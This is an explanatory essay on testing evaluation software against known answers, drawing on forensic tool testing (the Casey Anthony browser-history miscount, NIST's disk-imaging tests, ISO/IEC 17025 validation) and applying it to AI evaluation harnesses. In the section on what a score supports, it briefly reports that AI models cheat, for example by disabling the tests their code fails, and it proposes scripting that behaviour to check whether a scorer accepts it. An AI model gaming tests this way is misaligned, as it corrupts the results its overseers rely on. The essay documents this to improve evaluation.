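# Testing AI Evaluation Software Against Known Answers: The Precedent of Forensic Tool Testing and ISO/IEC 17025

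## Forensic tools, evaluation harnesses and known-answer tests

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of data from computers, phones and other devices, usually for a criminal investigation or a court. Examiners do nearly all of this with software, and the field's guidelines recommend testing it on data with known contents before using it on a case. AI evaluation also depends on software, called an evaluation harness, which gives tasks to an AI model, collects and scores its outputs, and reports a result. People cite that result as a measure of what the model can do or how safely it behaves. A known-answer test runs either kind of software on inputs whose correct result is known in advance, so any other result reveals a fault.

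Forensic examiners have written routines for testing their tools against known answers, but such routines are newer in AI evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### The browser history in the Casey Anthony trial

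In 2011 a court in Orlando, Florida, tried Casey Anthony for the murder of her two-year-old daughter, Caylee. Prosecutors argued that she had subdued the child with chloroform, and they cited searches for chloroform on the family computer, about three months before Caylee went missing, as a sign of planning. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Casey Anthony trial*, John Bradley, who developed the browser-history reader CacheBack, testified on 8 June that someone had gone 84 times to one page about making chloroform.

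The sheriff's office already had a report on the same history, made in August 2008 with a different program, NetAnalysis. That report listed one visit. Global News' *Computer expert in Casey Anthony trial backs off allegations* reports that Bradley redesigned CacheBack after testifying and that the new version's results matched those from NetAnalysis. ABA Journal's *Expert* also reports that Bradley accepted the figure of one. Bradley and the prosecutors still disagreed about disclosure. He said that nobody had corrected the record in court, and they answered that the defence had both sets of findings and used them in its closing argument. The jury acquitted Anthony on 5 July.

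Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* (2011) decodes the history file by hand and traces the 84 to the record for the MySpace home page. The company sells NetAnalysis, so it had a stake in the answer, but the decoding is specific enough to follow. At the time, Firefox kept its history in a text format called Mork. Each record in a Mork file lists numbered fields, and most fields point to a cell elsewhere in the file that holds the value. Field 86 is the visit count, and Firefox wrote it only from the second visit on, so a record without it means a single visit. The MySpace record had a last visit at 15:16:13 on 21 March 2008 and a count of 84. The record for the chloroform page had a time of 15:16:34, no field 86, and identical first and last visit times. CacheBack's report had joined the chloroform page to the MySpace time and count. According to trial testimony, it had also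 missed the MySpace record.

The examiners had checked their results by running a second program over the same evidence, a practice called dual-tool verification. CacheBack at first recovered nothing from the file. After Bradley worked on it over a few nights, CacheBack recovered 8,557 records, 320 fewer than NetAnalysis. Rogers and Craiger (2012) remark in *Scientific Validation of Digital Forensics Tools* that such a discrepancy means at least one of the tools has a problem. Identifying which one required a check independent of both programs, and Digital Detective did its hand decoding only after the verdict.

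Someone could have run a known-answer test first. A tester would visit one page 84 times and another page once in a fresh copy of the browser, record the visits, and run the program on the resulting history file. The file would need to include a page visited only once. If every page had several visits, every record would have a field 86, and a program that mishandled records without that field might well pass.

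*Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), a NIST review of the scientific basis of digital forensics, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Errors in forensic software are usually systematic. A flawed program can be right most of the time but wrong every time some obscure condition occurs. Running it on more ordinary cases does not expose the flaw, and an overall error rate may be misleading.

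One wrong count in a famous trial is poor evidence of how common such faults are. Rogers and Craiger also summarise a study of more than 150 tests on popular forensic tool suites, which used scripts to generate the evidence for combinations of Windows version and file system. They report that the results were generally accurate, with a few anomalies, and that user manuals sometimes failed to state a function's limits. These findings are reassuring about the common functions of established products, but less so about a parser that its developer had repaired for one file. Courts may not notice the difference. *When Disciplines Disagree*, an essay on the UCLA Law Review's site, argues that courts habitually overestimate the reliability of software-generated evidence because they underestimate the expertise needed to validate software.

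### What a known-answer test can establish

Different forensic tools block changes to the original device, copy its contents, recover deleted files, or parse the copy, which means working out how the stored data is structured so that a person can read it. The Anthony error was a parsing error. Lyle and colleagues warn that a faulty parser can display wrong data as well as leave data out, and wrong data is harder to spot because nothing is visibly missing.

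A known-answer test of a forensic tool's copying requires little judgment. *Minimum Requirements for Testing Tools Used in Digital and Multimedia Forensics* (2024), guidance from SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, has the tester copy a known dataset and compare the copy with the original, either bit by bit or by hash. A hash is a short value computed from all the data, and it changes if any of the data changes. A phone's hardware may alter stored data during normal operation, so two hashes can differ even when nothing is wrong. For phones, SWGDE therefore has testers check for known contacts, messages and pictures instead. AI models raise a similar difficulty, since the same prompt can produce different text on two runs.

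All of this depends on the test data. Guidelines from NIST (2022) define a forensic dataset as files or device data that somebody has created with desired attributes and "known content". Ground truth is what the tester independently knows to be in the data, and a reference dataset is one that comes with documented ground truth. *A template for creating and sharing ground truth data in digital forensics* (2024) proposes a minimum standard for this documentation because people who make such data have had little formal guidance. Guo and Slay write that validating a tool can be as simple as running it on a set of references, provided that the tool's functions and the expected results are known. Much of the difficulty with AI evaluation lies in meeting those two conditions.

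The term "known-answer test" is familiar from cryptography, where the correct answers are beyond dispute. NIST publishes test vectors that programmers can use to check an implementation of the AES cipher informally, but it says that passing them does not replace formal validation. For formal validation, a vendor needs a third-party laboratory accredited to do the testing under NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*.

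Three words need separating here, because people in both fields swap them freely.

- **Verification** is checking that software does what its specification says.
- **Validation** is showing with evidence that a method is fit for a stated use and that its limits are known.
- **Accreditation** is formal recognition by an authorised body that a laboratory is competent to perform named tests.

Lyle and colleagues note that a CRC, a type of checksum, is good at detecting accidental damage to a file, but that a malicious person can easily change the file without changing its CRC. A program could therefore compute CRCs flawlessly and pass verification, yet be unfit for detecting tampering. It would fail validation for that use, because ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, defines validation as verification in which the requirements "are adequate for an intended use".

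The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science providers*, guidance on validation for laboratories in England and Wales, adds that a laboratory can usually validate only the method as a whole, not a single tool within it. In its example, showing that a pipette moves the right volume of liquid does little to validate the DNA profiling method that uses it. Accreditation, by contrast, applies to the laboratory. In the cryptography programme, implementations are validated and laboratories are accredited, although what the programme calls validation is mostly verification in the sense above.

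### One question through an evaluation harness

An AI score comes out of a fairly long chain of processing, even though it looks simpler than a browser history. A made-up multiple-choice question is enough to show the steps: "Which planet has the shortest year?", with the options A Venus, B Mercury, C Mars and D Earth.

To **load the item**, the harness reads the question, the options and the reference answer from a file. An answer stored as the number 1 means B if the harness counts from zero and A if it counts from one. Some harnesses also shuffle the options and must then update the reference answer to match. A mistake at this stage attaches a value to the wrong record, much as CacheBack did.

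The harness builds the prompt by wrapping the question in instructions, and it may add worked examples or a request to reply with one letter. The wording can change how well a model does.

The harness calls the model by sending it the prompt with settings such as a length limit and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero and that two companies serving the same model may deliver materially different capabilities.

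An evaluation harness has to extract the answer from the model's reply. If the model replies that the answer is B, because Mercury takes 88 days and option A takes 225, a rule that picks the last option letter returns A. A rule that picks the first letter correctly returns B, but it would fail if the model discussed option A before settling on B.

The **scorer** is the part of the harness that decides whether an output is correct. Here it compares two letters. An essay or a piece of advice can't be scored that way, so many harnesses use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the output against written criteria.

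An evaluation score depends on how the results are aggregated. If a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly and eight calls time out, counting the timeouts as failures gives 75%, while leaving them out gives 150 out of 192, or 78.1%. With repeated attempts, the score also depends on whether every attempt must succeed or only one. If a model succeeds on a task three times in four, the chance that all of three attempts succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes both measures, the first for when consistency matters and the second for when one success is enough.

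**Report.** The harness prints the headline score, ideally with the settings, the uncertainty and a transcript (the full record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors). Reports often omit the uncertainty. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 harnesses and found that 22.8% could quantify it.

Zhao and colleagues also distinguish a harness from a benchmark. The benchmark consists of the tasks, reference answers and scoring criteria that the harness runs. In the example, the planet question and its answer belong to the benchmark, while the letter-picking rule and the treatment of timeouts usually belong to the harness. The distinction can be unclear because some benchmarks come with their own scoring code.

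When a model has to act over many steps, for instance to repair a program or book a flight, it needs a third piece of software, called a scaffold. This code lets the model use tools and returns the results to it. Anthropic calls it an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with an evaluation harness, and says that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. LM Eval is an evaluation harness, SWE-bench Verified (a set of real bug reports from Python projects) is a benchmark, and Claude Code is a scaffold. Changing any of them can change a score even if the model stays the same.

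### Three questions about a score

Anyone relying on a score needs to know whether the software computes what it is supposed to, whether the benchmark's answers are right, and whether the score supports the claim based on it. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the others. Zhao and colleagues treat the validity of a benchmark and the reliability of the software that runs it as independent problems, and a sound metric inside fragile software still produces an unreliable number.

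Known-answer testing checks the harness's computation directly. The tester replaces the AI model with a scripted model that returns prepared outputs. If these consist of 150 right answers, 42 wrong ones and eight simulated timeouts, and the documented rule counts timeouts as failures, the harness must report 75%. A score of 78.1%, which excludes the timeouts, reveals a fault. With a real model, both figures would look plausible because nobody knows what the model ought to score. Zhao and colleagues similarly note that a fault in a harness may appear only as a small shift in an average, whereas an ordinary software test passes or fails.

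The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends other checks, including small trial runs, reading transcripts and comparing results with scores that the developer or others have published. These are worth doing, but comparing results with published scores amounts to dual-tool verification. A mismatch does not show which result is wrong, and a match gives little assurance if both sides used the same faulty code.

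A known-answer test can only partly establish whether the benchmark's answers are right. Suppose the answer file wrongly lists Venus as the answer to a question. A tester who copies the expected results from that file will script a model that answers Venus, see it get full marks, and conclude that the harness works. Somebody has to work out the answer independently to find the error. Anthropic recommends a similar check for agent tasks, using a reference solution that is known to work and should pass every grader. If the solution fails, the task or the grader is broken. Anthropic adds that when a leading model never succeeds over many attempts, the task is usually broken. These checks help little where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

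Known-answer testing can show very little about whether a score supports the claim drawn from it. The Network distinguishes construct validity (whether an evaluation measures the ability it is supposed to measure) from external validity (whether results hold outside test conditions). A scripted model has no ability to measure, so running one cannot test either kind of validity, with one small exception. The Network lists ways in which models cheat, such as disabling the tests that their code fails, and a tester can script that behaviour to see whether the scorer accepts it. The rest of the evidence has to come from other methods, such as human baselines or checks on whether the questions were in the model's training data.

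The Anthony trial had a similar gap. Even with the count corrected from 84 visits to one, the jury still had to judge what that visit meant. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the defence suggested a joke photograph on a former boyfriend's MySpace page might have prompted the search. The jury could not have learned whether that was so from a test of either program.

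## How NIST tests a forensic tool

NIST has tested forensic software against known answers since 2002, in a programme called Computer Forensics Tool Testing (CFTT). At the start, no published standard described what a forensic tool should do, so NIST wrote its own specifications and checked products against them, a method called conformance testing. *Computer Forensic Tool Testing at NIST* (Lyle, 2006), written by the project's leader, compares forensic products to Swiss army knives because one product may copy disks, search for text and recover deleted files. Each function needs its own tests, so NIST tests functions rather than whole products.

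### From a committee's choice to a published report

A steering committee of law enforcement representatives picks a function for NIST to test, such as copying a disk, and at least one tool that performs it. A vendor may ask for a test, but the committee decides, according to NIST's *Methodology Overview* (2017). Lyle's slides add that the committee chooses the most widely used tools and that this may be unfair to vendors.

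NIST and law enforcement staff then write a specification for the function, consisting of requirements, test assertions and test cases. A requirement states what a tool must do. A test assertion turns it into a single statement that a test can confirm or refute. A test case is one run of the tool under stated conditions and usually checks several assertions. NIST posts the draft specification online, revises it after comments from examiners and other interested people, and designs a test environment. NIST's *General Test Methodology for Computer Forensic Tools* (2001) explains that the process is open because ISO/IEC 17025 suggests outside review where no standard test method exists.

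To test a tool, NIST obtains it, reads its documentation, selects the test cases that match its features, runs them and writes a report. The steering committee and then the vendor review the report before the US Department of Homeland Security publishes it. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, used to publish these reports. Every report should identify the exact version and patches of the product. NIST also posts the raw logs from many tests so that outsiders can check how it reached a result.

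NIST bases its requirements on what existing products do. Lyle and colleagues call the specifications descriptive rather than prescriptive and note that the field has no generally agreed requirements for each task. A tool that passes therefore does what NIST and its commenters expect, but the specification might omit a weakness shared by every product on the market.

### Copying a disk with known contents

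Disk imaging means copying the contents of a drive into a file, called an image, so that examiners can work on the copy. A drive stores its data in numbered blocks called sectors, traditionally 512 bytes each.

NIST's first draft of the main requirement was "All digital data is acquired". According to Lyle's slides, this was inadequate because certain settings can make a drive look smaller than it is, and some tools cannot detect the sectors those settings hide. The draft also required only a complete copy, but examiners need an accurate one as well. NIST replaced the draft with separate requirements to acquire all visible sectors, to acquire all hidden sectors, and to copy accurately whatever the tool acquires.

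NIST turned each requirement into a test assertion. In its *Digital Data Acquisition Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* (2005), assertion DA-AM-06 reads "All visible sectors are acquired from the digital source." To check it, a tester copies a drive with a known number of visible sectors and compares that number with the one the tool reports. For DA-AM-08, which covers accuracy, the tester first compares hashes and, if they differ, compares the data directly to find out how much is wrong.

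The tester prepares the drive with a NIST program called diskwipe, which writes each sector's address into that sector and fills the rest of the sector with a value unique to the drive. If a sector later appears in the wrong place, its contents show where it came from. The tester can then divide the drive into partitions (separately formatted sections) and install an operating system. Finally, the tester records reference hashes of the whole drive and, where needed, of each partition, to serve as the expected results.

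Lyle (2003), in *NIST CFTT*, lists conditions that can vary between tests, including the type of connection, the relative sizes of the two drives, the type of partition and the kinds of read and write error. Covering every combination would have taken more than 32,000 test cases. NIST dropped unlikely combinations and used methods such as pairwise selection, which ensures that any two settings occur together in at least one case. This makes the work manageable but can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined.

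### A fault in EnCase 6.5

NIST ran 51 test cases on the imaging function of version 6.5 of EnCase, a widely used forensic product. The National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Digital Data Acquisition Tool* (2009) gives the results. In case DA-07-NTFS, which NIST ran on 26 September 2007, EnCase had to copy one partition in NTFS, a Windows file system.

| | Known contents | EnCase 6.5's copy |
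|---|---|---|
| Number of sectors | 27,744,192 | 27,744,191 |
| Sectors 27,744,184 to 27,744,190 | Their own data | A repeat of sectors 27,744,120 to 27,744,126 |
| MD5 hash (first eight characters) | 92B27B30 | 494A6ED8 |

EnCase had missed the last sector and filled the seven sectors before it with data from 64 sectors earlier. To confirm the explanation for the repeated sectors, the testers built an image that matched it and got the same hash as EnCase.

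EnCase's log for this run reads "Completely Verified, 0 Errors". It lists one hash from the copying and another from the verification, and they match because both were calculated from the data in EnCase's copy. NIST found the fault only by comparing the result with what it already knew about the drive.

The report records the mismatch as "one sector missed" for assertion DA-AM-06, "some sector differs" for DA-AM-08, and "Expected results not achieved" for the case as a whole. Readers need to know exactly what each assertion covers, because the same results also list "Image file is complete and accurate" with the result "as expected". The full text of that assertion requires only that the image file match the data the tool acquired, which it did.

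The fault did little harm because, as Lyle and colleagues explain, NTFS stores no user data in those last eight sectors. A competing product, FTK Imager 2.5.3.14, left out all eight, and EnCase was apparently meant to do the same but stopped writing at the wrong point. They were discussing an older version, EnCase 4.22a. The National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Digital Data Acquisition Tool* (2008) shows the same seven sectors wrong in that version, so the fault was still present in version 6.5.

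An anomaly in these reports is any departure from the expected result, whether or not the vendor intended it. For example, EnCase 6.5 could replace readable sectors near a damaged one with zeros. The vendor had designed it to do so, and a user could avoid the loss by changing a setting.

NIST also has to rule out mistakes in its own tests. A tool can falsely pass if a step fails to run and the tester measures a disk left over from an earlier, successful test. Lyle's remedy is to wipe the destination disk at the start of every test. When a test fails, the staff look for a hardware or procedural problem, then compare the anomaly with known ones. If it is new, they wait to decide until they have run more cases.

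This caution proved useful early on, when the Linux copying program dd seemed to be altering the source drive, which would be a grave fault in a forensic tool. The cause was NIST's own procedure, because creating certain kinds of partition on the destination drive changed the source drive in the same computer. NIST then began installing the source drive after creating the partitions.

On another occasion, the testers simulated an unreadable sector for the copying program SafeBack, but SafeBack still produced a perfect copy. The testers knew at least one sector should differ. SafeBack had a second command for reading the disk, which the simulation did not block. Once the testers blocked both commands, the sector differed as expected. In later slides, Lyle accordingly calls for strict version control of the testing software and for revalidating it whenever it changes.

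### Shared data and shared tests

NIST publishes test data through its Computer Forensic Reference Data Sets (CFReDS), a collection of disk images from NIST and other organisations. Examiners use the images to test software, check equipment and practise. To test some functions, such as copying a disk, testers must prepare a physical device. Other functions, such as text search, work on an existing image, so NIST can give everyone the same small file.

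NIST's *Forensic String Searching Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* (2018) requires a text-search tool to return every string that matches a query and nothing else. NIST tests this with data whose contents are known. According to Lyle and colleagues, the data contains the word "DireWolf" 15 times, enough for one copy in a live file and one in a deleted file on each of seven file systems, plus one in unallocated space, the part of a disk that holds no current file. A unique number follows each copy, so the tester can tell which ones the tool missed. The data also includes near misses. A case-sensitive search for "wolf" should not return "WOLF", and a whole-word search for "Wolf" should not return "WereWolf".

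Recovery of deleted pictures is harder to score. A hash shows only whether a recovered file is perfect, so a file missing one sector fails just as a useless one does. *Tool Validation* (Lyle, 2018) describes a finer measure. Precision, P, is the share of returned sectors that belong to the original pictures. Recall, R, is the share of the original sectors that the tool returned. The F score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which equals 1 for a perfect result.

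One tool recovered eight TIFF pictures with an F score of 1.00, yet seven of them would not open. It had replaced the last sector of each file with unrelated data, and those few bytes were essential for display. NIST therefore also has two people check independently whether each picture is viewable. Both measures are needed because the F score did not reveal the defect, and the viewing test did not show that almost all of the data was there for an investigator to repair.

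NIST builds most of this data instead of taking it from real cases. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that real data has advantages, since ordinary computer use leaves files in disorderly layouts that may trigger a fault no designer thought of. However, it is difficult to establish everything a real disk contains, or to remove all the personal information from it. Constructed data has reliable ground truth, but it tests only the conditions somebody chose to include.

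Police1, a news site for police officers, reported that NIST could not keep up with the testing alone. Laboratories were also repeating each other's work. Livelsberger (2015) points out that they could not easily share results because they tested in different ways and wrote incompatible reports. NIST responded with Federated Testing, a free software package that lets laboratories run NIST's tests on their own equipment. The user selects the functions to test and follows the instructions, and the software generates a report in a common format. Laboratories may keep the report private or send it with their logs to NIST, whose staff review them before publishing the report.

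Each laboratory chooses its own test cases. NIST (2017) suggests in its slides that a laboratory might skip tests of damaged sectors because they are not usually an issue in its work. Another laboratory that often receives failing drives could then learn little from the report, even if the report listed no anomalies. Even when laboratories share reports, each still has a duty to validate its own methods.

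Police1 put early use at about 35 downloads a month, though one download may serve a laboratory for years. Lyle and colleagues estimate that the United States has at least 11,000 digital forensic laboratories. In 2022 they still found laboratories testing the same tools separately, using their own data and requirements and getting inconsistent results.

### What the tests have found

Lyle and colleagues report that, in tests of more than 250 widely used tools, most worked as intended "with only minor anomalies". The most serious failure NIST had seen, described in a 2003 report, was in SafeBack 2.0. In one configuration the program copied only 2,097,270 of a drive's 17,921,835 sectors, about 12%, but indicated success. An examiner might have realised that the copy was corrupt but could not have continued the analysis. The vendor fixed the problem within two days of hearing about it.

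In NIST's tests, write blockers, which let an examiner read a drive without changing it, nearly always worked, and the few exceptions mostly involved uncommon commands. Imaging tools sometimes missed rarely used areas at the end of a device. Phone tools often cut text short or failed to support a particular model. Programs that recover deleted files need more caution because they may leave out data or combine pieces of unrelated files. Lyle and colleagues advise examiners to check such results carefully before drawing any conclusion.

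This is a good record, but it covers popular tools that a committee selected, so it may not hold for obscure ones. Whether an anomaly is minor also depends on the case. Lyle gives the example of a search tool that found Chinese text in one common encoding, UTF-8, but not in another, UTF-16. That would not matter in an investigation with only English documents, but an examiner searching for a Chinese name could miss the main evidence.

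### Why a single error rate misleads

US courts often ask for a forensic method's error rate, which is one of the criteria for scientific testimony that follow from the Supreme Court's Daubert decision. An error rate makes sense for comparing fingerprints or DNA, where chance affects whether two samples seem to match. Forensic scientists resist giving one for software because its faults are mostly systematic.

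*Training on E3016-18 Standard Guide for Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia* (Guttman and Lyle, 2021) illustrates this with a program that computes MD5 hashes. The program is always correct on Linux. On Windows, it is correct for binary files, such as photographs, but wrong for text files, because Windows adds a character at the end of each line. Running it again on the same text file gives the same wrong answer.

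Suppose a tester tries the Windows version on 900 photographs and 100 text files, and it fails on all the text files. The overall error rate is 10%, but that figure is wrong for almost any actual use. The rate would be 0% for an examiner with only photographs and 100% for one with only text files. The MD5 algorithm does have a random error rate, the chance that two different files share a hash, but it is practically zero and can't be used to judge the faulty program.

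A success rate could still help a laboratory choose between tools if the laboratory knew that its future cases would resemble the test data. Lyle objects that the mix of cases changes with technology. When someone deletes a file, some file systems keep a record of all the places where its data was, some keep only the first, and some erase the record. A recovery program's success rate therefore depends on which devices people are using, and last year's figure may be obsolete.

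AI evaluation has both random and systematic errors. A model's answers may vary at random, but a harness that misreads a certain form of answer will misread it every time.

E3016, a guide from the standards organisation ASTM International, recommends an error mitigation analysis instead of a single error rate. In this analysis, examiners identify what is likely to go wrong and test their tools for it. They also follow written procedures, keep a history of problems, have colleagues review the work, and consider whether the result makes sense in context. Guttman and Lyle trace errors to the algorithm, the software that implements it, how someone carries out the procedure, and the examiner's interpretation. Tool testing mainly addresses errors in the software.

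Their example of a write-blocker test shows how this approach can help a court. With two types of drive and four types of connection, the test took eight runs and about half an hour. The device blocked everything it should have except one command, WRITE 16, over USB. Computers need that command only for drives larger than 2.1 terabytes, so an examiner can safely use the device with smaller drives but needs a different connection or blocker for larger ones.

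### Later versions and unfamiliar data

Testing can show that a program fails under some condition, but cannot prove it correct. Lyle and colleagues compare this to Karl Popper's view that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. They also accept that nobody can test every combination of tool, computing environment and source of evidence. A pass therefore applies only to the version, data and equipment tested.

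Vendors may change a product without telling users, even when they are fixing a reported fault. Lyle and colleagues describe write blockers that share their hardware with a bridge, a device that only connects two types of interface. If someone installs the bridge's firmware on such a blocker by mistake, it stops protecting the drive. Lyle and colleagues recommend retesting forensic tools after an upgrade, and whether to retest also arises as a question for evaluation harnesses.

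Publication can also lag behind new releases. NIST ran the EnCase 6.5 test case described above in September 2007 and published the report in September 2009. People may then omit the version number when they cite the result. Portland State University's *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media*, a course page, lists one write blocker as tested in May 2025 with firmware 6.6. For two others it gives only "NIST CFTT tested", so a student can't tell whether the result covers the device they have.

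A forensic tool can mishandle unfamiliar data even when the software hasn't changed. Tools usually take a while to support a new file system, and until then they often treat it as unallocated space, so the examiner may not see its contents as files. NIST's tests also become outdated. The 2005 imaging plan covered floppy disks but not mobile phones. NIST's *Digital Data Acquisition Tool Specification* (2017) revised the requirements because both storage technology and imaging tools had changed.

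Someone may also create data to defeat a tool. Lyle and colleagues warn that a person who expects to be arrested could plant code on a drive to make forensic software malfunction. They know of a demonstration of such an attack but no real case.

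## What ISO/IEC 17025 requires of a laboratory

A laboratory applies for accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 for particular tests. An accreditation body assesses the laboratory's competence to perform them and lists the ones it accepts in the laboratory's scope of accreditation. Under clause 5.3, a laboratory may claim conformity only for the activities it has documented, excluding work it regularly outsources. A police laboratory accredited for copying hard drives can't claim that accreditation for its phone examinations.

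The standard does not certify tools, and accreditation does not guarantee any single result. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, acknowledges in *Accreditation and Forensic Science* that no system of oversight can deal with deliberate misconduct. Accreditation also does not determine what a court will accept. The Forensic Science Regulator notes that courts in England and Wales may consider a method whose validation is incomplete, and may exclude results if nobody has shown the method to be reliable.

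ISO/IEC 17025:2017, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, applies to organisations of any size that do testing, calibration or the associated sampling. ISO reviewed and confirmed this edition in 2023. It has fewer prescriptive requirements and more performance-based ones than the 2005 edition, so laboratories have some freedom in how they meet it. Because the same clauses apply to a laboratory testing cement and one examining phones, accreditation bodies add criteria for particular fields. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing & Calibration* lists the Australian criteria, which include documents on forensic science and software testing.

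### The clauses that bear on software

| Clause | Subject | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Impartiality | Prevent commercial, financial or other pressures from compromising its work |
| 6.4 | Equipment | Make sure that equipment, including software, works properly, and check it again when necessary |
| 7.2 | Methods | Choose suitable methods, show that it can perform them, and validate any that are non-standard, modified or its own |
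| 7.6 | Measurement uncertainty | Evaluate how far a result might be from the true value |
| 7.7 | Validity of results | Monitor the whole testing process and record the data so that trends are detectable |
| 7.8 | Reporting | Give results clearly, with the information needed to interpret them |
| 7.10 | Nonconforming work | Act when work departs from its procedures or from what it agreed with the customer |
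| 7.11 | Control of data | Make sure that the systems handling its data work as intended |

A2LA, a US accreditation body, warned in July 2026 that laboratories must confirm that the software supplied with their equipment suits their own needs, even if the manufacturer has validated it, as laboratories often assume. Its example is measuring the stiffness of plastic samples by stretching them. One published method, ASTM D638, uses a secant modulus, the slope of a line from the origin to a point on the stress-strain curve. Another, ISO 527, uses a chord modulus, the slope between two points on the curve. A program that calculates the secant modulus correctly would still give the wrong answer to a laboratory working to ISO 527. An evaluation harness has the same problem if it reports whether any of three attempts succeeded when its user needs to know whether all of them did.

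Clause 7.7 covers staff and reporting as well as equipment. A2LA describes automated radio-testing systems that check themselves and correct for signal lost in the cables, but typically produce no data from the check, so the laboratory can't tell whether the loss has been growing. Automation also makes it harder to satisfy clause 6.2.3, which requires staff to be able to judge how much a deviation matters. Someone who has learned only to tick boxes and click "RUN" may not recognise that an instrument is overloaded. The laboratory must have at least one expert, though A2LA does not expect every operator to be one.

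ISO lists ownership, shared finances, contracts and payments for referring customers among the relationships that can threaten a laboratory's impartiality. Such relationships do not disqualify a laboratory, but it has to keep looking for these risks and be able to show how it removes or reduces each one. This matters in digital forensics because many laboratories belong to the police forces whose cases they work on.

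Measurement uncertainty is easiest to handle when the result is a number. The Forensic Science Regulator explains that experts tend to deduct three standard deviations from alcohol readings so that the true value is unlikely to be below the figure they report. No such calculation is possible for a phone message, whose timestamp may be precise to the second but wrong because the phone's clock was wrong. In such cases the laboratory has to identify what could make the result unreliable, reduce those influences where it can, and report those that remain.

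If a laboratory discovered that its phone tool had been shifting message times by an hour, clause 7.10 would require it to decide whether to stop work and whether earlier reports were wrong. Bringing in a new method can expose such errors, and the Forensic Science Regulator advises laboratories to consider how they would inform customers, police leads, prosecutors and the Regulator about them.

ISO defines "verification" much as software engineers do, but in forensic accreditation the word usually means showing that a laboratory can perform a method that someone else has already validated. Verification in this sense tests the laboratory, and tests the program only as part of the method. The Forensic Science Regulator prefers the term "internal validation" because people are less likely to misread it.

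### Validating a method for phone messages

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Method validation in digital forensics* divides validation into ten stages, from finding out what users need to putting the method into service. Suppose a laboratory wants to extract messages from one chat app on Android phones, mainly for harassment cases.

The laboratory starts with the people who will rely on the results. A detective may want the messages quickly, but the Regulator also counts the courts as end users. A court will want to know who sent each message, when, and whether any could be missing. The laboratory must also consider whether its output is fact, technical interpretation or opinion. The presence of a certain message on the phone is a fact, reading a status code in the app's database as "seen by the recipient" is technical interpretation, and naming the person who typed the message is an opinion.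 For interpretation and opinion, the laboratory must also assess the examiner's competence.

"All the messages" is too vague to test, so the laboratory writes a specification. This might cover every undeleted message in two named versions of the app on five phone models, with its text, sender, recipient and time. In a similar example from the Forensic Science Regulator, finding JPEG files by their file extensions is fairly easy to specify and test, but finding "all photographs" could require a great deal of testing and still leave doubt about unusual formats. Somebody then needs to compare the specification with the original request. If the specification omits something important, programmers will leave it out of the software, and independent testers may still pass the software.

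The laboratory also writes the method down as a standard operating procedure before testing it. The procedure covers the tool, the examiner's actions and any manual checks. The Forensic Science Regulator wants a clear break between developing a method and validating it, because a change that fixes one failure can invalidate tests the method has already passed.

Next comes a risk assessment, which asks how the method could mislead someone. It might miss messages (incompleteness) or lead an examiner to take a time in UTC for local time (misinterpretation). The Forensic Science Regulator divides inaccuracy into four kinds:

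- **Existence:** the report includes a message that was never on the phone.
- **Alteration:** the examination changes the data, for instance by marking an unread message as read. Examiners usually need to switch a phone on to get at its contents, so they can't block all writing to it as they would with a hard drive.
- **Association:** a real message appears in the wrong conversation. CacheBack made an association error when it attached the MySpace visit count to the chloroform page.
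- **Corruption:** the method fails to detect or compensate for damaged or missing data.

The Forensic Science Regulator expects incompleteness to be the most common problem in digital forensics and considers it less likely to cause a wrongful conviction. But the Regulator later acknowledges in the same guidance that missing messages might be the ones that clear a suspect. Case law is a poor guide to the size of the problem because evidence that nobody found seldom comes before a court.

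A laboratory can rank the risks with failure mode and effects analysis. For each step in the method, it lists what could go wrong, scores each failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection (here from 1 to 5), and multiplies the three scores. A wrong time conversion might score 4 for severity, 2 for frequency and 5 for difficulty of detection, which makes 40. An extraction that stops halfway with an error message might score 3, 3 and 1, which makes 9. The failed extraction happens more often, but the time error deserves more testing because an examiner probably wouldn't notice it. The scores are judgments, so their product gives an order of priority, not a probability. The Forensic Science Regulator sees an advantage over project management methods, which encourage the assessor to "accept" a risk that somebody else, such as a defendant, may bear.

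The laboratory sets its acceptance criteria before it sees any results. It might require that every message in the test data appear exactly once, with the right text, sender and time, and that no others appear. It could list the recovery of attachments as desirable instead of mandatory. The Forensic Science Regulator advises against agreeing to a 100% criterion except on data designed for the purpose, because nobody can confirm that a method has found everything on a real suspect's phone.

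If a criterion includes an error rate, the laboratory must work out how many samples it needs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one message in 100 goes wrong, it would need to test 299 messages without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. This assumes that errors occur at random. If the tool fails only on very long messages, testing 299 short ones will not detect the fault. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that a large number of samples can create a false sense of completeness if nobody has thought about which combinations of conditions matter.

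The validation plan specifies the tests, the data, the expected outcomes, what happens if a test fails, and the versions of the hardware, firmware, software and procedure. For this method, testers could send 400 scripted messages between two spare phones and log them. The messages should include whatever has caused trouble in similar methods, perhaps emoji, Arabic text, a very long message and one sent as the clocks change. After examining a phone with thousands of messages, testers should examine one that is nearly empty, to check that no data from the first phone appears in the second report. They then repeat tests at different times or on duplicate equipment, taking notes as they work.

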